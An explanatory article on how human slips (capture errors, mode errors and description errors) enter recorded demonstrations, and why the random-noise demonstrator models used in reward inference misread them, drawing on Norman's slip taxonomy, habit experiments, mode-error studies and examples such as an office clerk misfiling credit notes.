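# Capture errors and mode errors in demonstrations: why random-noise models misread them

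## What a learner infers from a demonstration, and where slips enter

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns a task from recordings of a person performing it instead of from written instructions. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as driving a car, moving a robot arm or navigating office software. The method is vulnerable to slips, which are actions that differ from what the person intended at that moment. Many slips recur in the same circumstances and go wrong in the same way. In a capture error, a practised routine takes over from a similar, rarer one. In a mode error, someone does what would have been right if the device had been in another state. In a description error, someone performs the right action on the wrong object because it is similar to the right one. Most algorithms that infer a person's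 goals from behaviour treat every departure from the best action as random noise. A slip that keeps repeating doesn't look random, so these algorithms can mistake it for something the person wants.

The running example is a clerk who files documents as they arrive while a software agent records her screen, clicks and keystrokes so that it can later do the filing itself. Nearly all the documents are invoices, which ask a customer for money. A few are credit notes, which cancel all or part of an earlier invoice and go in a separate folder. For both, she starts by opening the document, checking the customer's name, typing the date and opening a list of folders. The two routines differ only after that, when she picks the folder. Occasionally she puts a credit note in the Invoices folder by mistake, and the recording includes that click along with all the others.

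Companies now make such recordings from ordinary office work. In April 2026 Meta rolled out its Model Capability Initiative, which captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of its US employees to train AI models, according to a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline. An internal memo quoted in TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* told staff they could help the models "simply by doing their daily work". Many of them objected, and on 22 June Meta paused the programme after an employee reported that everyone at the company could access the data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended in mid-September, though not cancelled. It is unclear whether the recordings were used to train any model. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting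 Employee Data To Train Its AI* reported that one manager said the latest models had not used them, while another executive said they had been more useful than Meta expected. The skills Meta wanted to teach included choosing from dropdown menus, which is the step where the clerk's credit notes go wrong. People doing their daily work do not mark which of their clicks were slips.

### Copying an action and inferring a reward

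A learner can use the clerk's recording in two ways. The simpler is to copy her. The algorithm collects pairs of situations and actions and fits a rule, or policy, that predicts what she does in each situation. The agent then follows that rule. None of this requires inferring what the clerk wants. The algorithm treats her slips as examples like any others. If she files one credit note in ten under Invoices, and nothing in the recording distinguishes those cases, an agent that reproduces her frequencies will also misfile one in ten, while an agent that always takes her most frequent action will misfile none. But copying gives the agent little guidance once the firm changes its software or adds a folder the clerk never used.

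Reward inference, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, looks behind the actions. The algorithm searches for a reward function, a numerical score for states or outcomes, under which the clerk's behaviour makes sense. With that function in hand the agent can plan for itself, in software the clerk has never seen, and may in principle file better than she does. The price is an extra assumption. Nothing follows from actions about goals until one assumes something about how goals produce actions, and this assumption is the demonstrator model. Its place is easiest to see in the Bayesian form of the problem:

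P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Here R is a candidate reward function, and D is the recording, made up of the states s₁, s₂, … and the actions a₁, a₂, … the clerk took in them. P(R) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and ∝ means "proportional to". The demonstrator model gives each remaining factor, which is the probability that the clerk would take the action she took in a given state if R were what she cared about.

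If the learner assumed that a clerk always takes the best action, one misfiled credit note would have probability zero under her true reward function, and the learner would have to rule that function out permanently. To avoid this, noise models give mistakes a nonzero probability.

### The two standard noise models

The more common of the two is the Boltzmann-rational model, whose name comes from a formula of the same shape in statistical physics:

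P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s,a) is the value of that action, the total reward the person can expect from taking it and acting well afterward, which the learner computes from the candidate reward function. The exponential function exp turns values into positive weights, and dividing each weight by the sum of the weights of all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly value affects choice. At β = 0 the person picks among the available actions at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the best one. For any two actions a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]), so only the difference in value matters, and errors become rarer as the value they lose increases.

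In the epsilon-noise model the person takes the best action except with a small fixed probability ε, and then acts at random. If n actions are available,

P(a|s) = 1 − ε for the best action, and ε/(n − 1) for each of the others.

(Some versions spread ε over all n actions, the best one included, which changes the numbers slightly.)

Suppose the clerk's list has ten folders, and the right folder has value 1 and the others 0. With β = 5, the Boltzmann formula gives her a probability of about 94.3% of choosing the right folder and about 0.64% of choosing each wrong one. An epsilon-noise model with ε = 0.057 gives the same figures. The two models give different probabilities only when some errors are worse than others. If one of the wrong folders has value −1 because it is open to customers, the Boltzmann formula makes it about 148 times less likely than any other wrong folder, while epsilon-noise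 makes it just as likely as the others.

In both versions of the example, a misfiled credit note is no more likely to land in Invoices than in Contracts. Epsilon-noise cannot make Invoices the more likely error, and the Boltzmann formula can do so only by giving Invoices a higher value than Contracts. Neither formula has a term for the forty invoices the clerk has just filed.

### Slip, mistake and choice

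A departure from the best action may be a slip, a mistake or a deliberate choice. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as performing an action the person did not intend, and he set aside errors in goals, decisions and problem solving. Those errors are usually called mistakes. In a mistake, the person carries out the action as intended, but the plan or the knowledge behind it is wrong. In a deliberate choice, the person does what she intended and her plan serves what she wants.

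The same click can be a slip, a mistake or a deliberate choice. Suppose a clerk has a credit note open and selects Invoices. She may have meant to select Credit Notes and clicked Invoices out of habit, which is a slip. She may have clicked Invoices on purpose because nobody told her that the firm stopped keeping the two kinds of document together in the spring, which is a mistake. Or she may know the rule and choose to put this credit note beside its invoice because the auditor is coming tomorrow and will ask to see them together. The recorded click is identical in all three cases, but the learner should draw different conclusions. The choice is evidence that she values having the documents together, at least before an audit. The mistake is evidence that she wants to follow the firm's rule but has it wrong. The slip is no evidence that she wants credit notes in Invoices.

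The border between slips and mistakes is not perfectly clear. Norman counts mode errors as slips, although on his own account the person forms the intention, specifies the act and executes it correctly, but misclassifies the situation. Because that is a false belief, mode errors could also be seen as mistakes. His classification is still defensible, because the person does something she didn't intend. Someone who types a sentence into a program in command mode, for example, intends to write text but issues commands.

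### Norman's account of how slips arise

Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, used slips as evidence for a theory of how intentions turn into movements. Its basic unit is the schema, an organised body of knowledge that can direct action. Each schema covers only a little, so any ordinary activity needs many. The highest one, the parent schema, is the intention. It activates child schemas for the parts of the activity, and these may have children of their own. In a skilled activity, the person need only specify the parent schema, and the lower ones then run largely by themselves, except at critical choice points.

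Whether a schema takes effect depends on its current level of activation and its trigger conditions, the circumstances in which it is supposed to start. The match between conditions and circumstances need not be exact, and a highly active schema can start on a rather poor one. Norman's account depends on this looseness, because a system that required exact matches could not produce many of the slips that people report. Since most activities take a while, several intentions and all their child schemas are usually active at once.

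His own drive home illustrates the scheme. The intention to go home activates schemas for steering, braking and following the route, and each starts at the right moment while he talks to a passenger or listens to the radio. To stop at the fish store, which is along almost the same route, he needs one more schema, which must start at a particular junction. If that schema is not active enough when he gets there, he drives home without stopping at the store. Similarly, the clerk needs an additional schema to start at the list of folders.

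Norman sorts slips by the stage at which the process fails.

| Where the fault lies | Kinds of slip | An incident that Norman reports |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Mode errors (the person misclassifies the situation); description errors (the person specifies the act incompletely) | Someone picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" |
| Activating schemas | Capture errors (a better-learned sequence takes control); data-driven and associative activation (a thing in view, or a related idea, sets off another schema); loss of activation (forgotten intentions; skipped, repeated or misordered steps) | A man telephoning from outside a room dialled the room's number instead of the secretary's |
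| Triggering schemas | False triggering (swapped or blended components, thoughts that come out as acts, premature starts); failure to trigger | A runner who was counting steps answered a "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |

The categories are not exclusive, and Norman thinks most slips have multiple causes. He lists the bellowed "Come in" among the mode errors, but adds that incomplete specification seems to play a part and that the slip could also be a capture error.

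Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and the rest from earlier collections, notably that of the psychologist James Reason, and from studies and official reports of accidents and pilot error. From his own collection he analysed only slips that the person or an observer had written down immediately, where possible with a note of what the person had been thinking. He declined to give percentages because observers select what they record, it is sometimes hard to say what should count as an error, and he had aimed to sample every kind of slip rather than compile a complete record. The collection is therefore good evidence that slips fall into recognisable patterns, but it doesn't show how often they occur. It also supports his theory less strongly than its size suggests, because he drew the theory from the same incidents he then used it to classify. He saw the need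 for laboratory tests and expected that experimenters would be able to produce capture errors in particular.

People catch many of their slips, some just as the action begins, but they notice others much later or never. Norman's explanation is that to detect a slip, a person must compare the act with the intention at the same level of description. A clerk who checks only whether the document has saved will find that it has and move on to the next one without noticing the slip. Some slips therefore stay in a recording with no later correction to identify them.

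### When a deviation is systematic

Norman once told a conference audience that a speaker's work "tells us nothing of the reputation" of the information, paused, and corrected the word to "representation". He allows that the slip may have revealed doubts about the speaker's reputation, as a Freudian would suppose, but he points out that it "did not occur at a random time". It came when the sentence called for a noun with the same beginning and ending, so both its timing and its form depended on the context.

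A departure from the best action a* is a systematic deviation if the context c predicts both when it occurs and which wrong action the person takes. Context here covers everything that affects whether a slip occurs, such as recent actions, practice, interruptions and what the display shows. The first condition means that the probability of any error, P(a ≠ a* | s, c), changes with c. The second means that, given an error, the probabilities P(a | a ≠ a*, s, c) are concentrated on some particular wrong action that c predicts. Under epsilon-noise, the probability of an error is ε in every context, and each wrong action has probability 1/(n − 1) given an error. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, both probabilities can vary, but only with the values of the actions.

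Deviations may become more likely in certain circumstances, favour a particular wrong action, or do both. A tired clerk might choose wrong folders more often towards evening without favouring any one of them, and an epsilon-noise model would describe her well enough if ε rose with the hour. A faulty touchscreen that registers every tenth press one line too low produces errors at a steady rate, always in the same direction. The misfiled credit notes show both patterns if they cluster after long runs of invoices and end up in Invoices rather than in Contracts. Anyone who knew the order in which the documents arrived could then predict which credit notes were at risk and where they would go, without knowing the clerk's preferences.

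## Capture errors: when a practised routine takes over

A capture error is a slip in which a person intends one sequence of actions but follows a more practised one instead. The two sequences must resemble each other up to the point where she slips, and she must still hold her original intention then. As Norman put it, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." He classed slips separately if the person merely associated the two actions. For example, a speaker who had once lived near the Lick Observatory recommended it while picturing Palomar. This wasn't a capture error, because he hadn't started a practised routine and then failed to leave it.

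### From shared steps to the wrong branch

To reach the fish store, Norman must leave his usual route home at a junction. Until then, he can drive correctly for miles whether or not he remembers the fish, and nothing on the road will remind him if he has forgotten. At the junction, the familiar surroundings and the turn he has just made are enough to trigger the next part of the drive home, as they usually do. The schema for the fish store, which he set up for this one trip, has only a few seconds to take effect. If it doesn't, he drives on without hesitating and arrives "home, fishless".

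The clerk misfiles credit notes in the same way. When she opens a credit note, she recognises it and intends to file it in the Credit Notes folder. The steps before the list of folders are the same as for an invoice, so she can do them all correctly while her intention fades. When the list opens, she sees the same screen on which she has clicked Invoices forty times that morning. If her intention is still active enough, she picks Credit Notes. Otherwise she clicks Invoices, probably as quickly and smoothly as when Invoices is right.

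### What the account predicts

Capture errors should appear at branch points. The clerk can't make one while typing the date, because both routines require the same date in the same field. At the branch, the error should follow the routine that she has used more often or more recently. Reason, whom Norman quotes on this point, thought that practised movements intrude partly because they are frequent and recent, and that they are most likely to intrude when the person's mind is on something else. One of Norman's informants, who had recently played cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King". One of Reason's informants set out to fetch the car but stopped on the back porch on the way to put on gardening clothes.

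A clerk should therefore be more likely to enter a credit note as an invoice after forty invoices than after five other credit notes, and more likely to do so while on the telephone.

Norman and Reason based these predictions on reported slips, and such reports may exaggerate how often slips follow a habit. People are more likely to report finding themselves in gardening boots on the way to the car than pressing a meaningless wrong button. Experiments are needed to test whether practice makes slips more likely.

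### Overtraining and the slips-of-action test

If practice strengthens a response, people should find it harder to hold back once it is no longer useful. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) looked for this effect in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, using the slips-of-action test. Their 43 participants learned by trial and error whether to press a left or a right key for each of four abstract logos. A correct press earned a coin worth a point, and each logo had its own coin. Participants practised two of the logos 160 times each over three days and the other two only 32 times each, on the last day. In each block of the test that followed, two of the coins were worthless, and participants lost points if they pressed for them. Each logo appeared for one second, and participants had to keep pressing for the coins that still had value while holding back for the others. A press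 for a worthless coin counted as a slip of action.

Participants mostly managed this, and five times as much practice had no detectable effect on how well they distinguished good coins from bad. The Bayes factor was about 4 in favour of no effect, which is moderate evidence.

The same article reports four other failures. Two came from tasks in which people pressed pedals to avoid a shock or a loud noise. The other two were attempts to repeat a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, until then the only published demonstration that extended training makes people's responses insensitive to the value of the outcome. In the New York attempt, one group pressed keys for snacks about 1,900 times on average over one day, and another pressed about 8,600 times over three days. Participants then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Both groups then favoured the key for the other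 snack, and the heavily trained group did so no less than the lightly trained one.

Later attempts have had little more success. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) kept the reward desirable but made responding prevent it, and they didn't detect habits either. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition on slips, although repetition did make participants describe their responses as more automatic, and those who reported more automaticity made more slips. One explanation it offers is that a measurable change may take weeks or months of repetition. Even animals don't reliably show the effect. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that actions stayed sensitive to their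 outcomes after extensive training.

### Habits that appear when time is short

*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick et al., 2019) proposes that people in these experiments do form habits but have time to correct them. On this account, a stimulus makes a person prepare the habitual response without necessarily starting it. If she waits a little, her intended response replaces it, and an observer sees no sign of the habit.

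To test this, the experimenters had 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four Phoenician letters. After the participants had practised for 4,000 trials over four days, the experimenters swapped the correct keys for two of the letters. Without time pressure, participants learned the new arrangement in 44 trials on average, about the same as the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one, so by that measure they had no habit. The experimenters then varied the time available to prepare each response. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth, and the letter appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone.

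When people had less than about 0.3 seconds to respond, they guessed. Between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct before the swap. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. In the first 0.3 seconds after accurate responses became possible, presses of the old key were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. The difference fell to 7 points in the next 0.3 seconds, and some of it remained even when people had about a second to respond.

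Hardwick and his colleagues explain the pattern with a race. The habitual response becomes ready at time T_A and the intended one at a later time T_B. Both times vary from trial to trial, independently and with normal distributions. A person who starts to move at time t makes the habitual response if it is ready and the intended one isn't:

P(habitual response at t) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerk's habitual click is ready after 400 milliseconds on average (standard deviation 50) and the intended click after 600 (standard deviation 100). If she clicks at 500 milliseconds, the formula gives an 82% chance that she clicks Invoices. If she waits until 800, the chance is about 2%.

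### Why experts still slip

The race shows how practice can raise the slip rate. Suppose that further practice on invoices brings the habitual click forward to 350 milliseconds but doesn't change the timing of the intended click for credit notes. For a click at 400 milliseconds, the chance of a slip rises from 49% to 82%. For a click at 800 milliseconds, it doesn't change, because the habitual click was already ready by then. But practised people also tend to act sooner. If the clerk gets used to clicking at 700 milliseconds instead of 800, her chance of a slip rises from 2% to 16%, even if she prepares both clicks as fast as before.

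Hardwick and his colleagues found signs of both effects when 14 new participants practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. Under time pressure, these participants made their old responses in the critical 300 milliseconds 10 percentage points more often than the four-day group. Even without time pressure, they took 76 trials to learn the swapped keys, largely because they kept making the old responses, which they made quickly. The researchers think the habit itself may not have been any stronger. The model they had fitted to the four-day group closely predicted the higher peak when they changed only the speed of the habitual response.

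The people who trained for four days also became faster and made fewer errors on the arrangement they were practising. An expert demonstrator will therefore probably make fewer errors than a beginner, but a larger share of them will follow her routines. If a learner infers from her low error rate that any repeated departure is deliberate, it will mistake these errors for deliberate choices.

The laboratory rates don't apply to offices. Most clerks can take a second or two to choose a folder, and at that pace the race alone would produce almost no slips. The fitted model also includes occasional lapses, in which the intended response never replaces the habitual one. Slips in unhurried work would have to come mainly from these lapses, and the experiments provide much less evidence of how often people have them.

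### Withholding a response and choosing another

Time pressure doesn't fully explain why Hardwick's experiment found habits where the devaluation experiments didn't. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of just under 30 people on the same 1,440 trials over six days, then tested both groups with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. One group had to switch responses for some stimuli. With the least time, they were right on 89% of the unchanged stimuli but only 64% of the changed ones, and the rate of old responses fell by 28 percentage points as preparation time increased. The other group had to withhold responses whose outcome had lost its value, and they withheld about 83% of them even with the least time. Extra time reduced their unwanted responses only after Rafei and colleagues corrected for how readily people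 responded in general, and the reduction was much smaller than in the switching group.

Switching is closer to the clerk's situation, because she has to click on some folder, and her habit of clicking Invoices competes with her intention to click Credit Notes. In the slips-of-action test, people can avoid the error by doing nothing. The failures with that test are therefore weaker evidence against capture errors than they first appear, although they count against any general claim that more repetition means more slips.

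Another weakness of withholding tests is that they count a response as a habit even when the person made it because she misremembered the outcome. In the experiment by Rafei and colleagues, participants' memory of which stimulus led to which outcome had dropped from 93% to 79% correct before the final test. Those who remembered less also distinguished less between valued and devalued outcomes, though this correlation was significant only after the researchers excluded two people who had done the reverse of what the instructions said.

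A capture error involves a sequence of actions, but in all these experiments each response stood alone. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a routine. Its 60 participants pressed one of four keys according to where a target appeared, with 600 milliseconds for each press. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, which nobody had told the participants about. On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and participants could choose between them. One position was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions were better. In the repeating blocks, one of the two targets was always the next step in the sequence.

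Compared with blocks without a sequence, people chose the better target less often when the sequence pointed to the worse one, and more often when it pointed to the better one. This difference tended to be larger in people who had gained more speed from the sequence (r = 0.65). Practice made their ordinary presses faster and more accurate, but it made their choices worse when the routine conflicted with the goal. Wagner and colleagues described the pull of the routine by counting how often each possible next press had followed the participant's last two presses. Their models fitted better when they included this count, which a learner could compute from a recording.

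The routine's influence also differed between people. For 30 of the 60 participants, there was substantial evidence that its influence changed when it conflicted with the better choice, which Wagner and colleagues interpret as suppression of the habit. For seven, there was comparable evidence that its influence stayed the same. A single slip rate for everyone would hide these differences.

### Schemas or a recurrent network

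Norman described schemas in words, and in 2000 Cooper and Shallice turned a related theory into a computer model. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes this model as a hierarchical network of goals and action schemas. The schemas compete for selection, and a supervisory process can favour the one that serves the current intention. A capture error occurs when this support is missing at the point where the intended and practised routines diverge, and the practised schema has higher activation than the intended one.

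In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) trained a recurrent network, without explicit schemas, to produce the right action for each situation. The network's internal state at each step feeds into the next, and it has to carry whatever the network needs to remember about the task. Random disturbance can make this state drift towards that of a similar task, and the network then continues with the other task's actions.

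Both models predict that the visible error occurs at the branch point and favours the familiar routine. They differ on when a distraction is most likely to cause it. In the schema model, the critical moment is the choice itself. The network is more vulnerable earlier, in the middle of a subtask whose steps are the same in both tasks. Its states for the two tasks are most alike there, so a small disturbance can turn one into the other. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested this by repeatedly interrupting people who were making coffee. Interruptions in the middle of a subtask led to more slips at the next decision point than interruptions at its end. If the same holds for the clerk, a telephone call while she is typing the date is more likely to cause a slip than one just before she picks the folder.

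That result favours the network on timing, but it didn't settle the dispute. Cooper and Shallice, in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, ran further simulations and argued that the network fails without explicit schemas and goals. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique had mistaken implementation details for points of principle. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted their routines to changed circumstances quite readily, which is hard to explain if routines consist only of learned associations between successive steps. A learner can use what the models have in common without choosing between them, but it would have to record what happened during the shared steps as well as at the click.

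### Habits, preferences and forgotten intentions

Suppose the clerk puts an invoice in the Invoices folder while thinking about lunch. She clicked out of habit, but she also wanted the invoice there. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips and concluded that habitual responses become active regardless of people's goals, though people can also perform them in pursuit of those goals. Her click isn't a capture error, because it didn't replace anything she intended. But it is weaker evidence of her preferences than a deliberate click, since she might have made it even if her preferences had changed that morning. If her manager tells her to file one customer's invoices elsewhere and she agrees, the same click on that customer's next invoice is a capture error.

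Wood and colleagues cite the objection that nobody could refute the claim that every habit serves a goal, because one can always propose another goal, such as saving time. Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that this happens when an experiment doesn't reduce the value of an outcome enough. For example, a participant who keeps pressing for a snack may still want it.

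The case is different if the Credit Notes folder is at the bottom of a long list and the clerk clicks Invoices on purpose because she decides that scrolling down isn't worth the trouble. However practised the click, it is a choice, and it is evidence that she values the saved effort more than correct filing. Psychologists use the term "expected value of control" for what a person gains by overriding an easier response, minus the effort it takes.

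But she may instead decide only to work quickly and not to double-check, knowing that a few documents will be misfiled. That decision is evidence of how much errors matter to her, but each misfiled credit note is still a capture error if she meant to file it correctly. People who slip more do not necessarily care less. Wagner and colleagues expected that the participants who adjusted the routine's influence would be more motivated or more capable, and so would also choose better when no sequence was involved. But on the second day, these participants' choices depended less on the learned value of the targets.

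A forgotten intention can look like a capture error to an observer, but Norman puts it in a separate class. One of his informants illustrates the difference. He stood staring into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there. He had lost his intention, but no other routine had replaced it. Norman's own drive past the fish store is harder to classify. If someone had asked him just before the junction where he was going and he would have said "to the fish store", he still held the intention, and driving past was a capture error. If he had forgotten about the fish hours earlier and would have said "home", he was driving where he intended to go at that moment. That isn't a slip under the definition used here, although Norman would count it as one. Asking him wouldn't always settle the matter, because the question might remind him of the fish.

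The distinction hardly matters for inferring what he wants, because driving home isn't evidence in either case that he didn't want fish. It does matter for predicting when he will fail to stop. The risk of a capture error should depend on how well he knows the road home and what is distracting him at the junction, whereas the risk of forgetting the intention may depend more on how long ago he decided to buy fish and whether anything has reminded him since.

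## Mode errors and description errors: the wrong state and the wrong object

A capture error requires a practised routine, but even a beginner can lose track of the state a device is in or reach for an object that resembles the right one.

### What counts as a mode

Larry Tesler developed cut, copy and paste at Xerox and Apple as part of a long effort to rid software of modes. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, he defines a mode as a state of the interface that lasts for a time, doesn't belong to any one object, and only determines how the interface interprets input. Caps Lock is an example. While it is on, the same key produces "A" instead of "a".

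In *The Humane Interface*, Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, calls an interface modal with respect to a gesture only if its response depends on the current state and the user isn't attending to that state. By that definition, Caps Lock isn't a mode for someone who has just pressed it on purpose, but it becomes one when her attention moves to her next sentence. A list of a program's states would therefore not be enough to identify its modes.

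The definitions disagree about some cases common in office work. Typing on a Macintosh usually has little effect when no file is selected, but when one is, the letters may replace its name. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) calls this a common mode error. Tesler's definition would exclude it because the state belongs to a particular file. Norman uses the term more widely than either and includes the case of someone who reached up to take off glasses they weren't wearing.

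The wide sense is the useful one for inferring goals. Suppose the clerk thinks the cursor is in the date field, but she has selected the document in a list. When she types "4 March", she renames the document. A learner could conclude that she likes to name documents after dates, whether or not a selected document counts as a mode.

### Four letters in the wrong mode

Norman describes an experimental text editor, which he doesn't name, in which typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Digital Seams' *The Gypsy document editor* attributes the same accident to Bravo, a program that Xerox researchers built in the 1970s, and quotes Brad Myers's account of it. Bravo interpreted letters as text in one mode and as commands in the other.

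| Key | What the typist expects | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| e | Inserts "e" | Selects everything in the document |
| d | Inserts "d" | Deletes the selection |
| i | Inserts "i" | Switches to text mode |
| t | Inserts "t" | Inserts "t" |

Bravo could undo only the most recent action, so the undo command removed the "t" and left an empty document. The third keystroke put the editor into the mode the typist thought it was already in, so her typing worked normally from then on.

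In vi, another editor with separate modes, a longer word can run entirely as commands. Sophos' *Larry Tesler of copy and paste fame dies at 74* gives the example of "riddle" typed in command mode. "ri" replaces the character under the cursor with an "i", "dd" deletes the whole line, "l" moves the cursor right and "e" moves it to the end of a word. The editor stays in command mode, so whatever the typist enters next will run as commands too.

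In both cases the typist pressed the right keys for what she wanted to do. If a*(s, m) is the best action in situation s when the device is in mode m, then in a mode error

a = a*(s, m′) for some other mode m′, but a ≠ a*(s, m).

Mode errors are very unlike random noise because the action fits the person's goal even though the outcome doesn't. Four letters drawn at random would spell "edit" about once in 457,000 attempts, so if those letters appear just where the sentence needs that word, a learner has good reason to think the person was trying to write it.

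But a person who wanted to clear the document and start again with a "t" would have pressed the same four keys. Many actions are right in some mode for some goal, so the formula alone isn't enough to identify slips. The learner needs other evidence about the goal, such as a half-finished sentence before the cursor or a rapid series of undo commands afterwards. It also needs a log of keystrokes, which preserves the word "edit", because a log of executed commands would contain "select all, delete, insert", which looks like a decision to start over.

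Mode errors also tend to come in runs. A mode lasts until someone or something changes it, so one oversight can spoil every action until the person notices. Suppose the filing program saves each document to whichever folder the clerk opened last, and she forgets that she opened last year's folder to look something up. The next twenty documents go into the wrong folder. Either standard noise model would treat these as twenty independent errors.

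### What changes the rate of mode errors

Sellen and colleagues measured mode errors in a simplified copy of vi. Twelve experienced vi users and twelve people who had never used it moved through a text and typed "errorerror" after each of 75 capitalised words. In two of the four conditions, they pressed "i" to enter text mode and Escape to leave it. In the other two, they held down a foot pedal while they typed. For each method, the screen turned dark pink in text mode in one condition and stayed white in the other. Every few seconds a second computer beeped, and they had to click on a number there before returning to the text, so they had to keep working out which mode they had left the editor in.

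The experimenters chose the word "errorerror" because typing it uses none of the keys that moved the cursor (h, j, k, l and the space bar). They could therefore recognise errors by telling an attempt to type from an attempt to move. They also knew what each participant was trying to do, because they had set the task. Someone who records a clerk at work doesn't choose the text or set the task, so they have neither advantage.

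Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors. The switching method accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the number of errors, depending on how strictly the experimenters counted them, and the screen colour accounted for 4% to 5%. The colour helped the experts only when they switched modes from the keyboard. Sellen and colleagues caution that such comparisons depend on the particular pedal and colour, and that a flashing screen might have been harder to miss.

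A second experiment, with fifteen experts, tested whether the pedal worked because it occupied a foot or because people had to keep pressing it. It added a pedal that participants pressed once to enter text mode and again to leave. On the strict count, this pedal was no better than the keyboard, while the pedal they had to hold down led to significantly fewer errors than either. The effort of holding the pedal down seems to have reminded people which mode they were in.

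Sound also cut mode errors by a third in a 1986 experiment by Monk, which Sellen and colleagues cite. Each keystroke made a sound that depended on the mode. Because the sound came only with a keystroke, it could alert people to an error but not prevent the first wrong keystroke. A foot pedal let people feel which mode they were in before they typed.

These results are hard to explain with a fixed error rate. Turning the screen pink doesn't change what a keystroke does or the consequences of an error, so a Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed β would predict the same number of errors on a pink screen as on a white one, as would an epsilon-noise model with a fixed ε. A learner could fit a separate β or ε for each display, but it would first have to record what the display showed.

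The comparison between experts and novices fits the Boltzmann-rational model better. Experts made more mode errors on average, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts recover from errors so easily that they can tolerate making more, while novices are careful because a wrong key can lose them a lot of time. The Boltzmann formula also makes an error more likely when the person loses less by it.

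The strict count left out experts' frequent habit of pressing Escape when they were already in command mode, which in vi normally does nothing except cause a beep. Many experienced users do this as an easy way to make sure of the mode, so the keypress suggests that the user isn't certain which mode she is in. Because it doesn't change the document, a learner that looks only at the document might mistake it for a slip.

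Hesitation may be another clue. In the first experiment, people resumed editing sooner after an interruption when they used the pedal, which the experimenters attributed to less confusion about the mode. The screen colour had no such effect. In the second experiment, the differences in resumption time were not significant, so a pause is weaker evidence than a wrong keystroke.

### Autopilots and robot arms

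On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320, Air Inter flight 148, hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The crew used one knob to set the autopilot's descent target as either an angle or a vertical speed, and a separate control to select the mode. Depending on the mode, the digits "33" could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. The approach called for about 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the intended rate.

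The French investigators thought mode confusion was one of the most likely explanations but couldn't confirm it. The crew might have selected the intended mode and then entered the wrong value, and the investigators couldn't completely rule out a fault in the control unit. If it was a mode error, the pilots entered the right number for the descent they wanted. No one could have inferred their goal from the descent rate alone.

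Autopilots and other automated systems can also change modes without any action by the user, so a pilot who knew the mode a minute ago may be wrong about it now without having forgotten anything. Office software does the same when a dialog box appears while someone is typing and the program treats the "y" in the next word as a yes. To predict such errors, a learner must know when the device last changed mode and whether the person or the software changed it.

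Some people who produce demonstrations for robots work with modes all the time. A robot arm can typically move and turn its hand in six ways, but a simple joystick controls only two or three at once, so the operator has to switch between modes. Pushing the stick forward moves the hand forward in one mode and tilts it in another. Suppose an operator wants to move a cup of water towards a shelf but has left the arm in the tilting mode. When she pushes the stick forward, the water spills onto the floor. To a learner that sees only the arm's movements, this looks the same as pouring the water out on purpose.

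Error rates from text editing are a poor guide to how often this happens. The operator can see the arm move the wrong way and will probably stop within a second or two. She may then switch modes and push the stick forward again. This sequence is informative because she gives the same input before and after the switch, and only the second push has the effect she wanted. A learner can notice this only if the recording includes both the stick input and the mode.

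### Description errors

People can also act on the wrong object when they are right about the state of everything. One of Norman's informants meant to put the lid on the sugar bowl but put it on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Another meant to press the button that turned off a camera's exposure meter but pressed the shutter button and took a picture. A third threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket.

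In Norman's account, the intention contains only a partial description of the object. "The container with the round opening" is enough to find the sugar bowl if nothing else on the table has a round opening. If a coffee cup is beside it, the description fits both, and the person may reach for either. The wrong object therefore has to share the features in the description. Someone using this description might put the sugar bowl's lid on a cup or a jar, but not on a plate.

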